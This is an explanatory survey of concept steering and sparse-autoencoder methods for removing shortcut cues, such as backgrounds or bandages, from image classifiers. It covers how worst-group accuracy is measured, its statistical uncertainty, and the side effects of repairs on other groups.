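# Steering learned concepts to repair image classifiers: effects on minority groups and side effects

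## Why does an accurate image classifier fail on minority groups, and how is that measured?

Concept steering is a family of techniques for correcting a trained neural network while it runs. An engineer finds the part of the network's internal activity that carries an unwanted cue and removes or alters that part, without changing the trained weights. In image classifiers, the target is usually low accuracy on some rare kind of picture despite high average accuracy. The standard example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds well overall but makes mistakes when a waterbird stands on land.

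A deep image classifier passes an image's pixels through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the image's representation at that layer. The last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the final representation, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in the literature, adjusts the weights to minimise the average error over the training images. If nearly every waterbird in the training set floats on water, a number that tracks water predicts the label almost as well as numbers that track beaks and feet, and the weighted sum can draw on any of them.

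Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under other conditions. The word is also used for the cue such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. One network they describe recognised cows on grass but missed them elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. An ordinary test set does not reveal either fault, because it comes from the same source as the training set and the cue is just as reliable there. To distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, a test needs images in which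 the cue and the label disagree.

The classifier relies on the background even though the bird is a better guide to the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on generated images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. When both shapes were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger one. At an availability ratio of four, it still relied more on the larger shape when that shape was less predictive. This may largely explain the reliance on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object in front of them.

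### Four datasets and their groups

Most of the evidence on repairing shortcuts comes from a few datasets that include the shortcut's value for every image. A group is all the images that share a label and a shortcut value, such as waterbirds on land. A minority group is one that is rare in the training data, usually because its shortcut value tends to appear with a different label.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) and land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land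 and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56 match the figures Sagawa and colleagues give. Copies of the dataset differ slightly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, which gives the same total but with twelve more images labeled as waterbirds instead of landbirds.

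CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is gender. Its 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. Dark-haired people are split almost evenly between women and men, but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier that answers "dark" for every man is correct for 98% of them.

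The medical example comes from ISIC, an archive of skin-lesion photographs that a classifier must sort into malignant and benign. About half the benign images show a coloured patch or bandage beside the lesion. Papers divide the images into different groups, so two "worst-group" figures for ISIC may not be comparable. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) follows the older convention of three groups (benign with patch, benign without, malignant), under which ordinary training does worst on benign lesions without a patch, where an error is a false alarm. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues) uses four groups, with bandages in 0.5% of the malignant images. Its worst group is malignant lesions with a bandage, where an error is a missed cancer. The photographs contain other cues too. In a count that it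 calls very rough, *Interpretations are useful* (2019) found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks had also learned that cue.

The UrbanCars dataset has two built-in shortcuts, the background scene and a second object. To make it, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted city cars (sedans, hatchbacks) and country cars (trucks, vans) onto urban or rural scenes and added an object at the side, such as a fireplug or a cow. In the training images, the scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Label, scene and object together define eight groups. Both cues match the car in 90.25% of training images, only the scene matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The training set has 4,000 images per class (according to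 the paper's supplement), so neither cue matches in just 20 images across the two classes.

### Worst-group accuracy

Accuracy on a group is the share of its images that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these shares:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct images in g ÷ all images in g)

Average accuracy weights each group by its frequency, so minority groups have little effect on it when the data is skewed. A Waterbirds model that is right on 99% of the two large groups and 40% of the two small ones would classify about 4,509 of 4,555 images and 96 of 240 images correctly, or 96% overall. A rule that ignored the bird and used only the background would score 95%.

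Worst-group accuracy is useful because it is a lower bound on accuracy for every possible mixture of the listed groups. If the classifier is used where the groups occur in other proportions, its accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Sagawa and colleagues show this in terms of expected loss. The bound does not apply to groups that were not listed.

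Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group, so the network had fitted the 56 exceptional waterbirds without learning to classify new ones reliably.

Average accuracy also depends on how the test groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class of the Waterbirds test set, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. They then weight the test groups by their training frequencies when they compute the average. Without that weighting, the imaginary model above would score 69.5% instead of 96%. Ahsan and colleagues test on equal numbers from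 each group, and their ordinarily trained ResNet-50 averages 82.7% on Waterbirds. That lower average doesn't necessarily mean it is a weaker model than the one with 97.3%.

Recent measurements show the same pattern on all four datasets. The UrbanCars row comes from Wang and Lu (2026, *Inference Dynamics*), who averaged results over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Smallest training group | Average, ordinary training | Worst group | Source |
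|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | waterbirds on land (56) | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| CelebA | gender | blond men (1,387) | 94.8% | 41.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| ISIC | bandage | malignant with bandage (0.5% of malignant) | 71.6%, groups weighted equally | 33.5% | Ahsan and colleagues |
| UrbanCars | scene and side object | both cues wrong (0.25%) | 94.7% | 47.7% | Wang and Lu |

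Worst-group accuracy varies considerably with training details. On UrbanCars, Alavi (2026) got 20.0% in *Peel, Don't Whack*, while Wang and Lu got 47.7%. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 63.7% after tuning for the worst group, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Much of a 30-point gain from a repair may therefore reflect a poor starting point, and the only safe comparison is with the same network before the repair, in the same experiment.

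### How uncertain a small-group score is

The groups that matter most are the ones with the fewest test images. If a classifier has a true accuracy p on some group, and the test set contains n images drawn from that group, the measured accuracy scatters around p with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so a score of 78% on them has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 180) = 0.031, or about 3 points. The 95% interval, roughly two standard errors either way, runs from 72% to 84%. For the 642 waterbirds on land, a score of 22% has a standard error of about 1.6 points and an interval from 19% to 25%. Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors with their results (1.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA for tuned ordinary training), and the formula gives the same values.

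Many papers instead use the ± sign for the spread over a few runs with different random seeds. This spread measures how much the result depends on chance during training, but not how much it depends on which images are in the test set, since every run uses the same test images. Ahsan and colleagues report 33.5 ± 1.5 on ISIC's worst group over three seeds, but they test on only 100 images per group, which gives that score a sampling error of 4.7 points.

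The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below the true lowest value. With several runs, the result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking the minimum. Suppose two groups score 60% and 70% in one run and 70% and 60% in the next. Averaging the worst score from each run gives 60%, while averaging each group's scores first and then taking the lowest gives 65%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* has a mismatch of this kind between two of its tables, and explains it.

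Steering makes one part of this easier. It gives two versions of the same classifier, before and after, and both can label the same images. Suppose the score on the 180 blond men goes from 140 correct to 150, a gain of 5.6 points. Treated as two independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points, and the gain could well be luck. But most images get the same answer from both versions, and those cancel. What counts is b, the number of images that went from wrong to right, and c, the number that went from right to wrong. The gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

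SE of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If steering repairs 12 images and breaks 2, the net gain of 10 images has a standard error of 2.0 points. McNemar's test gives the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2, which is 1.3%. If steering instead repaired 35 images and broke 25, the net gain would be the same, but the standard error would be 4.3 points and the evidence of a real improvement would be weak. A paired comparison is therefore usually more sensitive than an unpaired one, and it also shows damage that the net figure hides. Repeated training runs can be paired in the same way, and Alavi uses a paired t-test to compare networks that share a seed.

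### Random controls and the choice of settings

Removing almost anything from a representation changes some predictions, and the change can improve accuracy on the worst group by accident. In Waterbirds, the worst group consists of waterbirds, so an intervention that only makes the classifier predict "waterbird" more often will raise that group's accuracy without reducing the classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Researchers can control for this by repeatedly removing the same number of randomly chosen features, or a random direction of the same size, and measuring how far the intervention's gain exceeds the gains from random removal.

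Two results from neighbouring methods suggest how much of the improvement can be accidental. Alavi retrained a classifier on edited pictures from a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a faint stock-photo watermark. Well-chosen edits raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. Edits picked at random from the same library raised it to 76.3%, though some of that ten-point gain must come from random picks that happened to change the background or the watermark. Wang and Lu altered representations at a layer picked separately for each image. This raised worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds and UrbanCars, from about 62% to 85.6%. Picking the layer at random raised it to 79.7%, three quarters of the improvement.

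The control has to resemble the real intervention. Alavi's procedure tests whether a suspected shortcut matters by editing it and measuring how the classifier's scores change. When the controls were small pixel-level changes, the test also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. It confirmed none once a placebo of this kind served as the control.

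The choice of settings is a less obvious source of false gains. Steering requires choosing which layer to alter, which features, and how strongly. Somebody who tries twenty combinations on the test images and reports the best one has partly selected for luck. If all twenty were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, or nearly 6 points for the 180 blond men. The true inflation is smaller because trials on the same images have correlated errors, but it always makes the result look better than it is.

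Researchers usually make such choices on a validation set, a separate batch of images, and keep the test set for one final measurement. Li and colleagues choose when to stop training this way, and Wang and Lu choose their layers and thresholds. Ahsan and colleagues use 200 images per group for validation and another 100 for testing. Validation groups can also be tiny (133 waterbirds on land, 182 blond men), which makes the choices unreliable but doesn't bias the final score. The Waterbirds validation set has the two backgrounds in equal numbers within each class, as *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) also notes. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data. Computing worst-group accuracy on validation images also requires group labels for them, so a method advertised as needing no labels may still use them at this step.

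### When one group's gain is another's loss

Worst-group accuracy reflects only the lowest-scoring group, so a repair can harm other groups without the score showing it. When a classifier relies on a single shortcut, such as water in the background, removing that shortcut can hurt the groups it helped. The classifier must then recognise a gull at sea by its shape. Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar effect in training when they overcompensated for group size. Small groups, such as waterbirds on land, improved at the expense of large ones, such as landbirds on land. Average accuracy partly reveals this harm because larger groups count for more. A one-point drop for the 3,498 landbirds on land lowers the average by 0.73 points, while a ten-point gain for the 56 waterbirds on land raises it by only 0.12.

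When a classifier relies on two shortcuts, removing one can reduce accuracy on a minority group without changing worst-group accuracy, and average accuracy barely reflects the loss because the group is small. Alavi analyses a linear classifier in which the object and each shortcut add or subtract a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose the bird contributes 2, the background 4 and the watermark 3, and a positive total means a correct answer. A picture with a matching background and a misleading watermark scores 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, so it is classified correctly. Removing the background's contribution lowers the score to 2 − 3 = −1, and the picture is misclassified because the background no longer offsets the watermark. A picture in which both cues mislead goes from 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 to −1, which is nearer the boundary but still wrong. Worst-group accuracy therefore stays at zero, while accuracy on the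 group with only a misleading watermark falls from 100% to zero.

Alavi's theorem covers retraining on edited images, but in one of its two settings (logistic regression with unlimited data), retraining does not change the weights on the bird and the other shortcut. Retraining is then equivalent to deleting the background's term from a finished classifier, so the same arithmetic applies to steering. In that model, removing one more shortcut never lowers the worst group's accuracy, though it can lower the accuracy of individual groups.

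The trained networks behaved much as predicted. On the Waterbirds version with watermarks, neutralising the background alone raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Neutralising the watermark alone lowered accuracy on birds on a misleading background by 5.7 points. These losses were small because the pretrained network recognised the birds well. In a harder test, which used cats and dogs with four artificial cues each stronger than the animal itself, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points for groups exposed in the same way.

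Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for UrbanCars, where worst-group accuracy covers only cars for which both the scene and the side object mislead. They added three gaps, each measuring the drop from average accuracy in one case: when only the scene misleads, when only the side object does, and when both do. In Alavi's runs, a retraining method called Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the scene gap, but the side-object gap widened to 16.4 points.

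## How are interpretable features found inside a trained classifier?

To remove a shortcut from a classifier, engineers first have to find it in a representation made up of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. There are two main ways to do this. One is to start with a suspected concept, such as "water", and use example images to estimate a direction for it in the representation. The other is to train a second network to break the representation into thousands of features, then look for the shortcut among them.

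### Concept directions

The first route assumes that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction: adding water to a picture moves its representation the same way, whatever else the picture shows. The engineer picks a layer, gathers some images with the concept and some without, runs them all through the classifier and records the representation a(x) of each image x. The simplest estimate of the direction is the difference of means:

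d = (mean of a(x) over images with the concept) − (mean of a(x) over images without it)

The older and more common estimate comes from a linear classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. It answers "present" when w·a(x) + b is positive, and its weight vector w serves as the direction. Been Kim and colleagues introduced such vectors in 2018 as concept activation vectors (CAVs). Any linear classifier will do. Ridge regression, for example, chooses w and b to minimise

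Σᵢ (tᵢ − w·a(xᵢ) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where tᵢ is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that the second method is flawed because it tunes a classifier's weights to separate two sets, and the best separation may use numbers that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and water raises the first by 1 but doesn't affect the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that each number has a variance of 1, half of it shared because both vary with the picture's brightness, which is unrelated to water. Subtracting half of the second number from the first then removes some of the variation caused by brightness, which makes water easier to detect. The best separating weights are therefore (1, −0.5). They raise the water detector's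 accuracy from 69% to 72% but point 27 degrees away from the concept. An engineer who steers along them also changes the second number, even though water doesn't affect it.

In general, unpenalised least-squares weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance of the representations within each set. They point along d if the unrelated variation is equally strong in all directions, which is unlikely in a trained network. The units also matter, because multiplying one number in the representation by a thousand makes the concept's effect on it a thousand times larger but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression a thousand times smaller.

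Pahde and colleagues propose cov(a, t)/var(t) instead, which measures how each number in the representation a changes with the concept label t. For a 0/1 label, this equals the difference of means d, because if a fraction p of the images has the concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)d and the variance is p(1 − p).

To test the estimates, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin lesion with and without a printed timestamp, and took the change in representation as the true direction. On three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, but the classifier weights separated the two sets better. This makes the weights better for detecting a concept and the difference of means better for changing it.

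The better direction also repaired the classifier more, but it lowered accuracy on clean images more. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated direction, which is a form of retraining, not steering. A ResNet-18 that had learned the timestamp shortcut was 54% accurate when every test image carried a timestamp. Fine-tuning raised this to 59% when the direction came from the weights of a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier for this purpose, and to 73% when it came from the difference of means. On clean images, accuracy fell from 84% to 82% with the weights and to 76% with the difference of means. On hand X-rays with artificially raised brightness, the same architecture did better with logistic-regression weights (74%) than with the difference of means (67%).

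A direction is also specific to the layer where it was estimated. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* that there may be no single vector in the next layer that has the same effect for every image. This is because of the ReLU, a common step between layers that sets negative numbers to zero. If adding the vector pushes a number across zero for some images and not for others, its later effect depends on the image. The direction also depends on the example images used to estimate it. If the stripes in those images are always on the left, the direction can represent "stripes on the left".

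### When the shortcut and the label occur together

The difference of means has a serious weakness of its own when the example images come from biased training data. Let y be 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, let s be 1 for a water background and 0 for land, and suppose that the bird and the background make separate contributions to the representation:

a(x) = a₀ + y·u + s·v + noise

Here u is the bird's direction and v is the background's, which is the one to be removed. Averaging over all images with water gives a₀ + P(y = 1 | s = 1)·u + v, and averaging over all images with land gives a₀ + P(y = 1 | s = 0)·u. Their difference is

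d = v + [P(y = 1 | s = 1) − P(y = 1 | s = 0)]·u

In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. The estimated background direction is therefore v + 0.84u, where v is the true background direction and u is the bird direction, so removing it would also remove much of the bird information the classifier needs. The problem is milder in CelebA, where about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the estimated gender direction includes only 0.22 times the hair-colour direction.

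A linear classifier trained to detect the background can also rely on the bird, because the bird helps predict the background. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that such classifiers often detect a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside it.

The remedy is to compare images of the same class. Among waterbirds alone, y is 1 on both sides of the subtraction, so u cancels and only v is left. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, estimate their "bias vector" this way:

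r = (mean over the class's overrepresented group) − (mean over its underrepresented group)

The models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass one vector per patch through the layers. They also pass along an extra vector, called the class token, which the final layer takes as input. The mean is calculated over class tokens, separately for each layer.

This remedy adds noise because one of the two means now rests on a minority group. The random error in each number of r is proportional to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which is 0.137 for waterbirds (1,057 and 56 images) and 0.076 for landbirds (3,498 and 184), so the landbirds give a direction with a little over half the error. If the bird and the background contribute separately, both classes give estimates of the same v, and an engineer can use either or average them. If water changes the representation of a duck differently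 from that of a sparrow, the two directions will differ. Even within a class, other things can vary with the shortcut. The pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds limit this problem, but blond men and blond women in CelebA may also differ in age or lighting.

### Sparse autoencoders

The second route finds features without anyone naming a concept in advance. It is needed because most neurons, the individual numbers in the representation, respond to several concepts. Ordinary training doesn't reward the network for giving each concept its own neuron, and a layer may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

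Suppose, for example, that two neurons have to represent three concepts, and the network places them 120 degrees apart, with water at (1, 0), forest at (−0.5, 0.87) and beak at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three, but the concepts can still be recovered if few of them occur at once. When only water is present, measuring the representation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1 for water and 0 for the other two, which is correct.

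A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set of directions from data. It has an encoder, which turns a representation x into a long list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b_dec

Each dⱼ is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and fⱼ(x) is that feature's strength for the image or patch. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

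‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which drives most of them to zero. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more features than neurons could reconstruct x in countless ways, most of which a person could not interpret. Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead set all but the k strongest features to zero.

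Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. Each layer's vectors have 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 64 times as many features (49,152). In one SAE, a typical image patch activated 300 to 700 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Comparable SAEs for the language model GPT-2 have only 20 to 50 features active at a time.

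The reconstruction error, ε(x) = x − x̂, is the part of the representation that the decoder fails to rebuild. In the example with two neurons, a picture with both water and a beak has the representation (0.5, −0.87). The encoder finds each concept at half its true strength, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original, and the other half ends up in the error. The same happens in real SAEs when the dictionary lacks a concept or the penalty shrinks its strength. Part of a shortcut can therefore remain in ε(x), and switching off features will not remove that part.

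SAE training uses no labels, so someone has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates this by giving a multimodal language model those images, with the active regions marked, and asking for a short description. Joseph and colleagues found that the top images for neurons showed mixtures of concepts, while those for SAE features showed blond hair or land and water backgrounds.

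They also counted how many words in a 5,000-word vocabulary CLIP could be pushed towards by turning up a single unit in its last layer. A quarter of the SAE features (some 12,000 units) reached about 550 words, while a quarter of the neurons (only 192 units) reached about 50, so the neurons reached more words per unit. The SAE's advantage here is its larger dictionary, which makes it more likely that some feature closely matches the shortcut.

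### Picking the shortcut's features

With tens of thousands of features, the engineer needs a rule for finding the few that carry the shortcut. Joseph and colleagues split the training images into a set A with the shortcut and a set B without it, and select every feature whose mean strength is sufficiently higher in A:

mean of fⱼ over A > mean of fⱼ over B + τ

They try values of τ between 0.000001 and 1 and keep the one that works best on validation images. The rule works in only one direction. If A holds the water backgrounds, the rule can find features for ocean and lake, but finding features for forest would need a second pass with the sets swapped.

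Correlated labels also distort this score. In the Waterbirds training set, a feature with a strength of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird would have a mean 0.84 higher on water backgrounds than on land backgrounds. A perfect water-background feature would score 1, so it is easy to choose a threshold that fails to separate the two, although the validation step should reject settings that switch off too many bird features. Computing the gap within each class would reduce the bird feature's score to zero.

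A second rule ranks features by their correlation with the shortcut labels. If a fraction p of images has the shortcut, the correlation equals the mean gap multiplied by √(p(1 − p)) and divided by the feature's standard deviation. A weak but reliable feature can therefore outrank a strong but erratic one. Features that respond to the class can still score highly when the class is correlated with the shortcut. The imaginary bird feature, for example, has a correlation of 0.87 with the background. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) ranks the dimensions of a different kind of learned code by their correlation with the class labels. This requires no shortcut labels, but a high-scoring dimension could represent either a shortcut or the object.

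A third rule uses the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distribution of a feature's strengths rather than their mean. It is computed by sorting the strengths in each set, pairing them off in order and averaging the absolute differences. If a feature's strength is always 1 in one set and equally often 0 or 2 in the other, the means are equal but the distance is 1.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three rules for finding gender features in a dictionary of 16,384 CLIP features. The first ranked features by the Wasserstein distance between their activations on images of men and on images of women, and the second by their weights in a linear classifier for gender. The third replaced gender labels with CLIP's own scores for captions such as "a photo of a male", and ranked features by their correlation with those scores. The researchers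 removed the selected features' direction in the same way each time, then measured the gap between the gender mix in CelebA search results and that of the dataset. The gap was 0.114 before any change. It fell to 0.035 with the distance rule and 0.056 with the classifier weights, but rose to 0.165 with the caption scores. The first two rules did equal damage to hair-colour classification, so the distance rule did not do better simply by removing more information. However, a rule that works well for balancing search results may not do as well for worst-group accuracy.

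All three of these rules need either shortcut labels or a good description of the shortcut, while ConceptScope needs only class labels. Choi and Lim first set aside features that are essential to a class. To identify them, they hide the region where a feature is active, then hide everything else instead, and check how CLIP's confidence in the class changes. They flag a remaining feature as a possible bias if its mean strength in the class is more than one standard deviation above that of the other remaining features. *ConceptScope* found the Waterbirds backgrounds this way. However, they test each class separately, so a background that is equally common in every class could also be flagged. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses gradients to look for shortcut features without labels.

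### Present in a layer or used for the decision

A classifier can contain a feature for water without relying on it. At the last layer, moving the representation by v changes a label's score by w·v, where w is now the classifier's own weights for that label. In an example from Pahde and colleagues, the concept points along (1, 1) and the weights are (1, −1). Their dot product is zero, so the concept has no effect on the score, even if a separate linear classifier can detect it perfectly from that layer.

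At earlier layers, the gradient of the score replaces w. Kim's method for testing sensitivity to a concept takes the dot product of the gradient and the concept direction for each image and counts how often the result is positive. The test is only as accurate as the direction it uses. In the same example, using the difference of means as the direction correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, while using the weights of a support vector machine gave a sensitivity that depended on unrelated noise.

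*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares two models to separate whether a classifier represents a concept from whether it uses it. The researchers ran an automatic search for concepts in a model trained with a shortcut and followed the resulting visual patterns from layer to layer. The patterns predicted the label in biased data but stopped doing so when the data changed. The researchers then found the same patterns, still easy to separate, in a model trained without the bias, which shows that it represented the shortcut even though its training didn't encourage using it. In that model, the patterns predicted the label again when the biased data returned. The patterns could be traced through most layers and weakened only at the final stage, where the network pools its spatial detail. Weakening them by intervention changed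 how much the prediction relied on them, which is direct evidence of use.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for signs that a classifier uses a concept, without intervening on the classifier. It measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label, rather than whether the concept is readable on its own. The method finds the combination of concepts and labels that varies most closely with some combination of the layer's activations, subtracts it and repeats. It then divides the explained variance among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight and crediting each later concept only with what is left. Suppose a representation depends entirely on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. Income alone would appear to explain 25% of the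 variance, but it explains none after sex is counted.

They tested this on skin-lesion classifiers by adding a black microscope border to some melanoma images. A network trained without the border cannot have learned to use it, but linear classifiers gave it as much as 12% of the total importance when most melanomas in the audit images had the border. Scores based on concept directions also stayed high, including those from the covariance method of Pahde and colleagues, so a more accurate direction evidently doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concept. ICON put the border's share below 1% in the last two layers. In networks trained with the border on up to 90% of melanomas, the border's share of the final score rose to 43%.

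Both a clean network and one trained with the border on 40% of melanomas represented the border in their early layers. From the fourth layer before the output onwards, the border remained prominent in the network trained with it but disappeared from the clean one.

The researchers tested ICON on a brain-scan classifier with a shortcut that nobody had planted. The classifier distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the classifier on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

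When two concepts overlap, ICON credits their shared variance to the stronger one. This is a convention, since no calculation on the same images can determine which concept the shared variance belongs to. In the Waterbirds training set, bird and background share about three quarters of their variance, so an audit there could give one nearly all the credit and miss the other. The test set would be a better choice because its backgrounds are balanced. ICON also assumes that concepts have linear effects on the representation, and Rane and colleagues advise confirming its findings with separate tests. Wang and Lu run a simple test before they study any cue. They remove the cue from the image, leave the rest unchanged, and keep the case only if the score for the predicted label drops by more than a set amount.

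## How does changing a feature change the prediction?

An engineer who has found a shortcut's direction or SAE features can change them in several ways, and the choice determines which images' scores change. In the formulas below, h is an image's representation, h′ is the steered version, and v is the concept direction scaled to length 1. The dot product v·h is the image's component along v, which measures how far h extends in the concept's direction.

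### The operations

The simplest operation subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction:

h′ = h − αv

Every image moves by the same amount, whether or not it shows the concept, and somebody has to choose α. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, a benchmark for steering image models, point out that too strong a push can damage the model and that how to tune α is still an open question. They use projection instead, which has no strength to tune:

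h′ = h − (v·h)v

This formula subtracts each image's component along v, so that component becomes zero for every image. The abstract of Gupta and colleagues' paper describes subtracting a bias vector, but their method uses this formula.

Zero may be an unusual value for the component, even among images without the concept. A third operation therefore moves it to a reference value z:

h′ = h − (v·h − z)v

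*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) sets z to the average over images without the unwanted cue. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues write the same operation as adding a multiple of the direction, and they calculate that multiple separately for each image.

With an SAE, the engineer encodes the representation, sets a chosen set F of features to zero and decodes the rest:

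h′ = h − Σ_{j in F} fⱼ(h)dⱼ − ε(h)

Here fⱼ(h) is the strength of feature j, dⱼ is its direction and ε(h) is the reconstruction error. This error is lost because the decoder's output replaces the original representation. To amplify a feature, the engineer sets its strength to a high value s instead of zero, which adds (s − fⱼ(h))dⱼ.

### The effect on a linear final layer

If the classifier's last layer receives the steered representation directly, the effect is easy to calculate. The layer computes a label's score as w·h + b. Replacing h with its projection gives

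w·h′ + b = w·h + b − (v·h)(w·v)

so projection changes the score by −(v·h)(w·v). The change is zero if the image has no component along v, and also if the classifier's weights ignore that direction. Steering therefore matters only when the image has the concept and the classifier uses it. With two labels, the prediction depends on the difference between their scores, so w should be the difference between their weight vectors. A concept that raises both scores equally has no effect on the decision.

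The same algebra shows that projecting out v at the last layer is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − (w·v)v. An engineer could make that edit once and get identical predictions without steering.

Subtracting a fixed vector is a much weaker repair because it changes every image's score by the same amount, −α(w·v), which is equivalent to changing the constant b. One label becomes more likely for all images, but the classifier relies on the background as much as before.

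In a simplified example, the representation has only two numbers, h = (bird, background). The bird value is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background value is 1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier has weights w = (2, 3), so its score is 2·bird + 3·background, and a positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on land, (1, −1), scores 2 − 3 = −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. The true background direction is v = (0, 1), so v·h = −1 and w·v = 3. Projection removes the component of h along v, which changes the score by −(v·h)(w·v) = +3, to 2, and the bird is classified correctly.

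Suppose the engineer's estimate of the direction is somewhat wrong, with v = (0.6, 0.8). Then w·v = 3.6. For the waterbird on land, v·h = −0.2, so the score rises by only 0.72, to −0.28, and the answer is still wrong. For the waterbird on water, v·h = 1.4, so the score falls by 5.04, from 5 to −0.04, and a correct answer becomes wrong.

| Image | h | Before | Projection along (0, 1) | Projection along (0.6, 0.8) |
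|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | −0.04 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1 (wrong) | 2 | −0.28 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −5 | −2 | 0.04 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | 1 (wrong) | −2 | 0.28 (wrong) |

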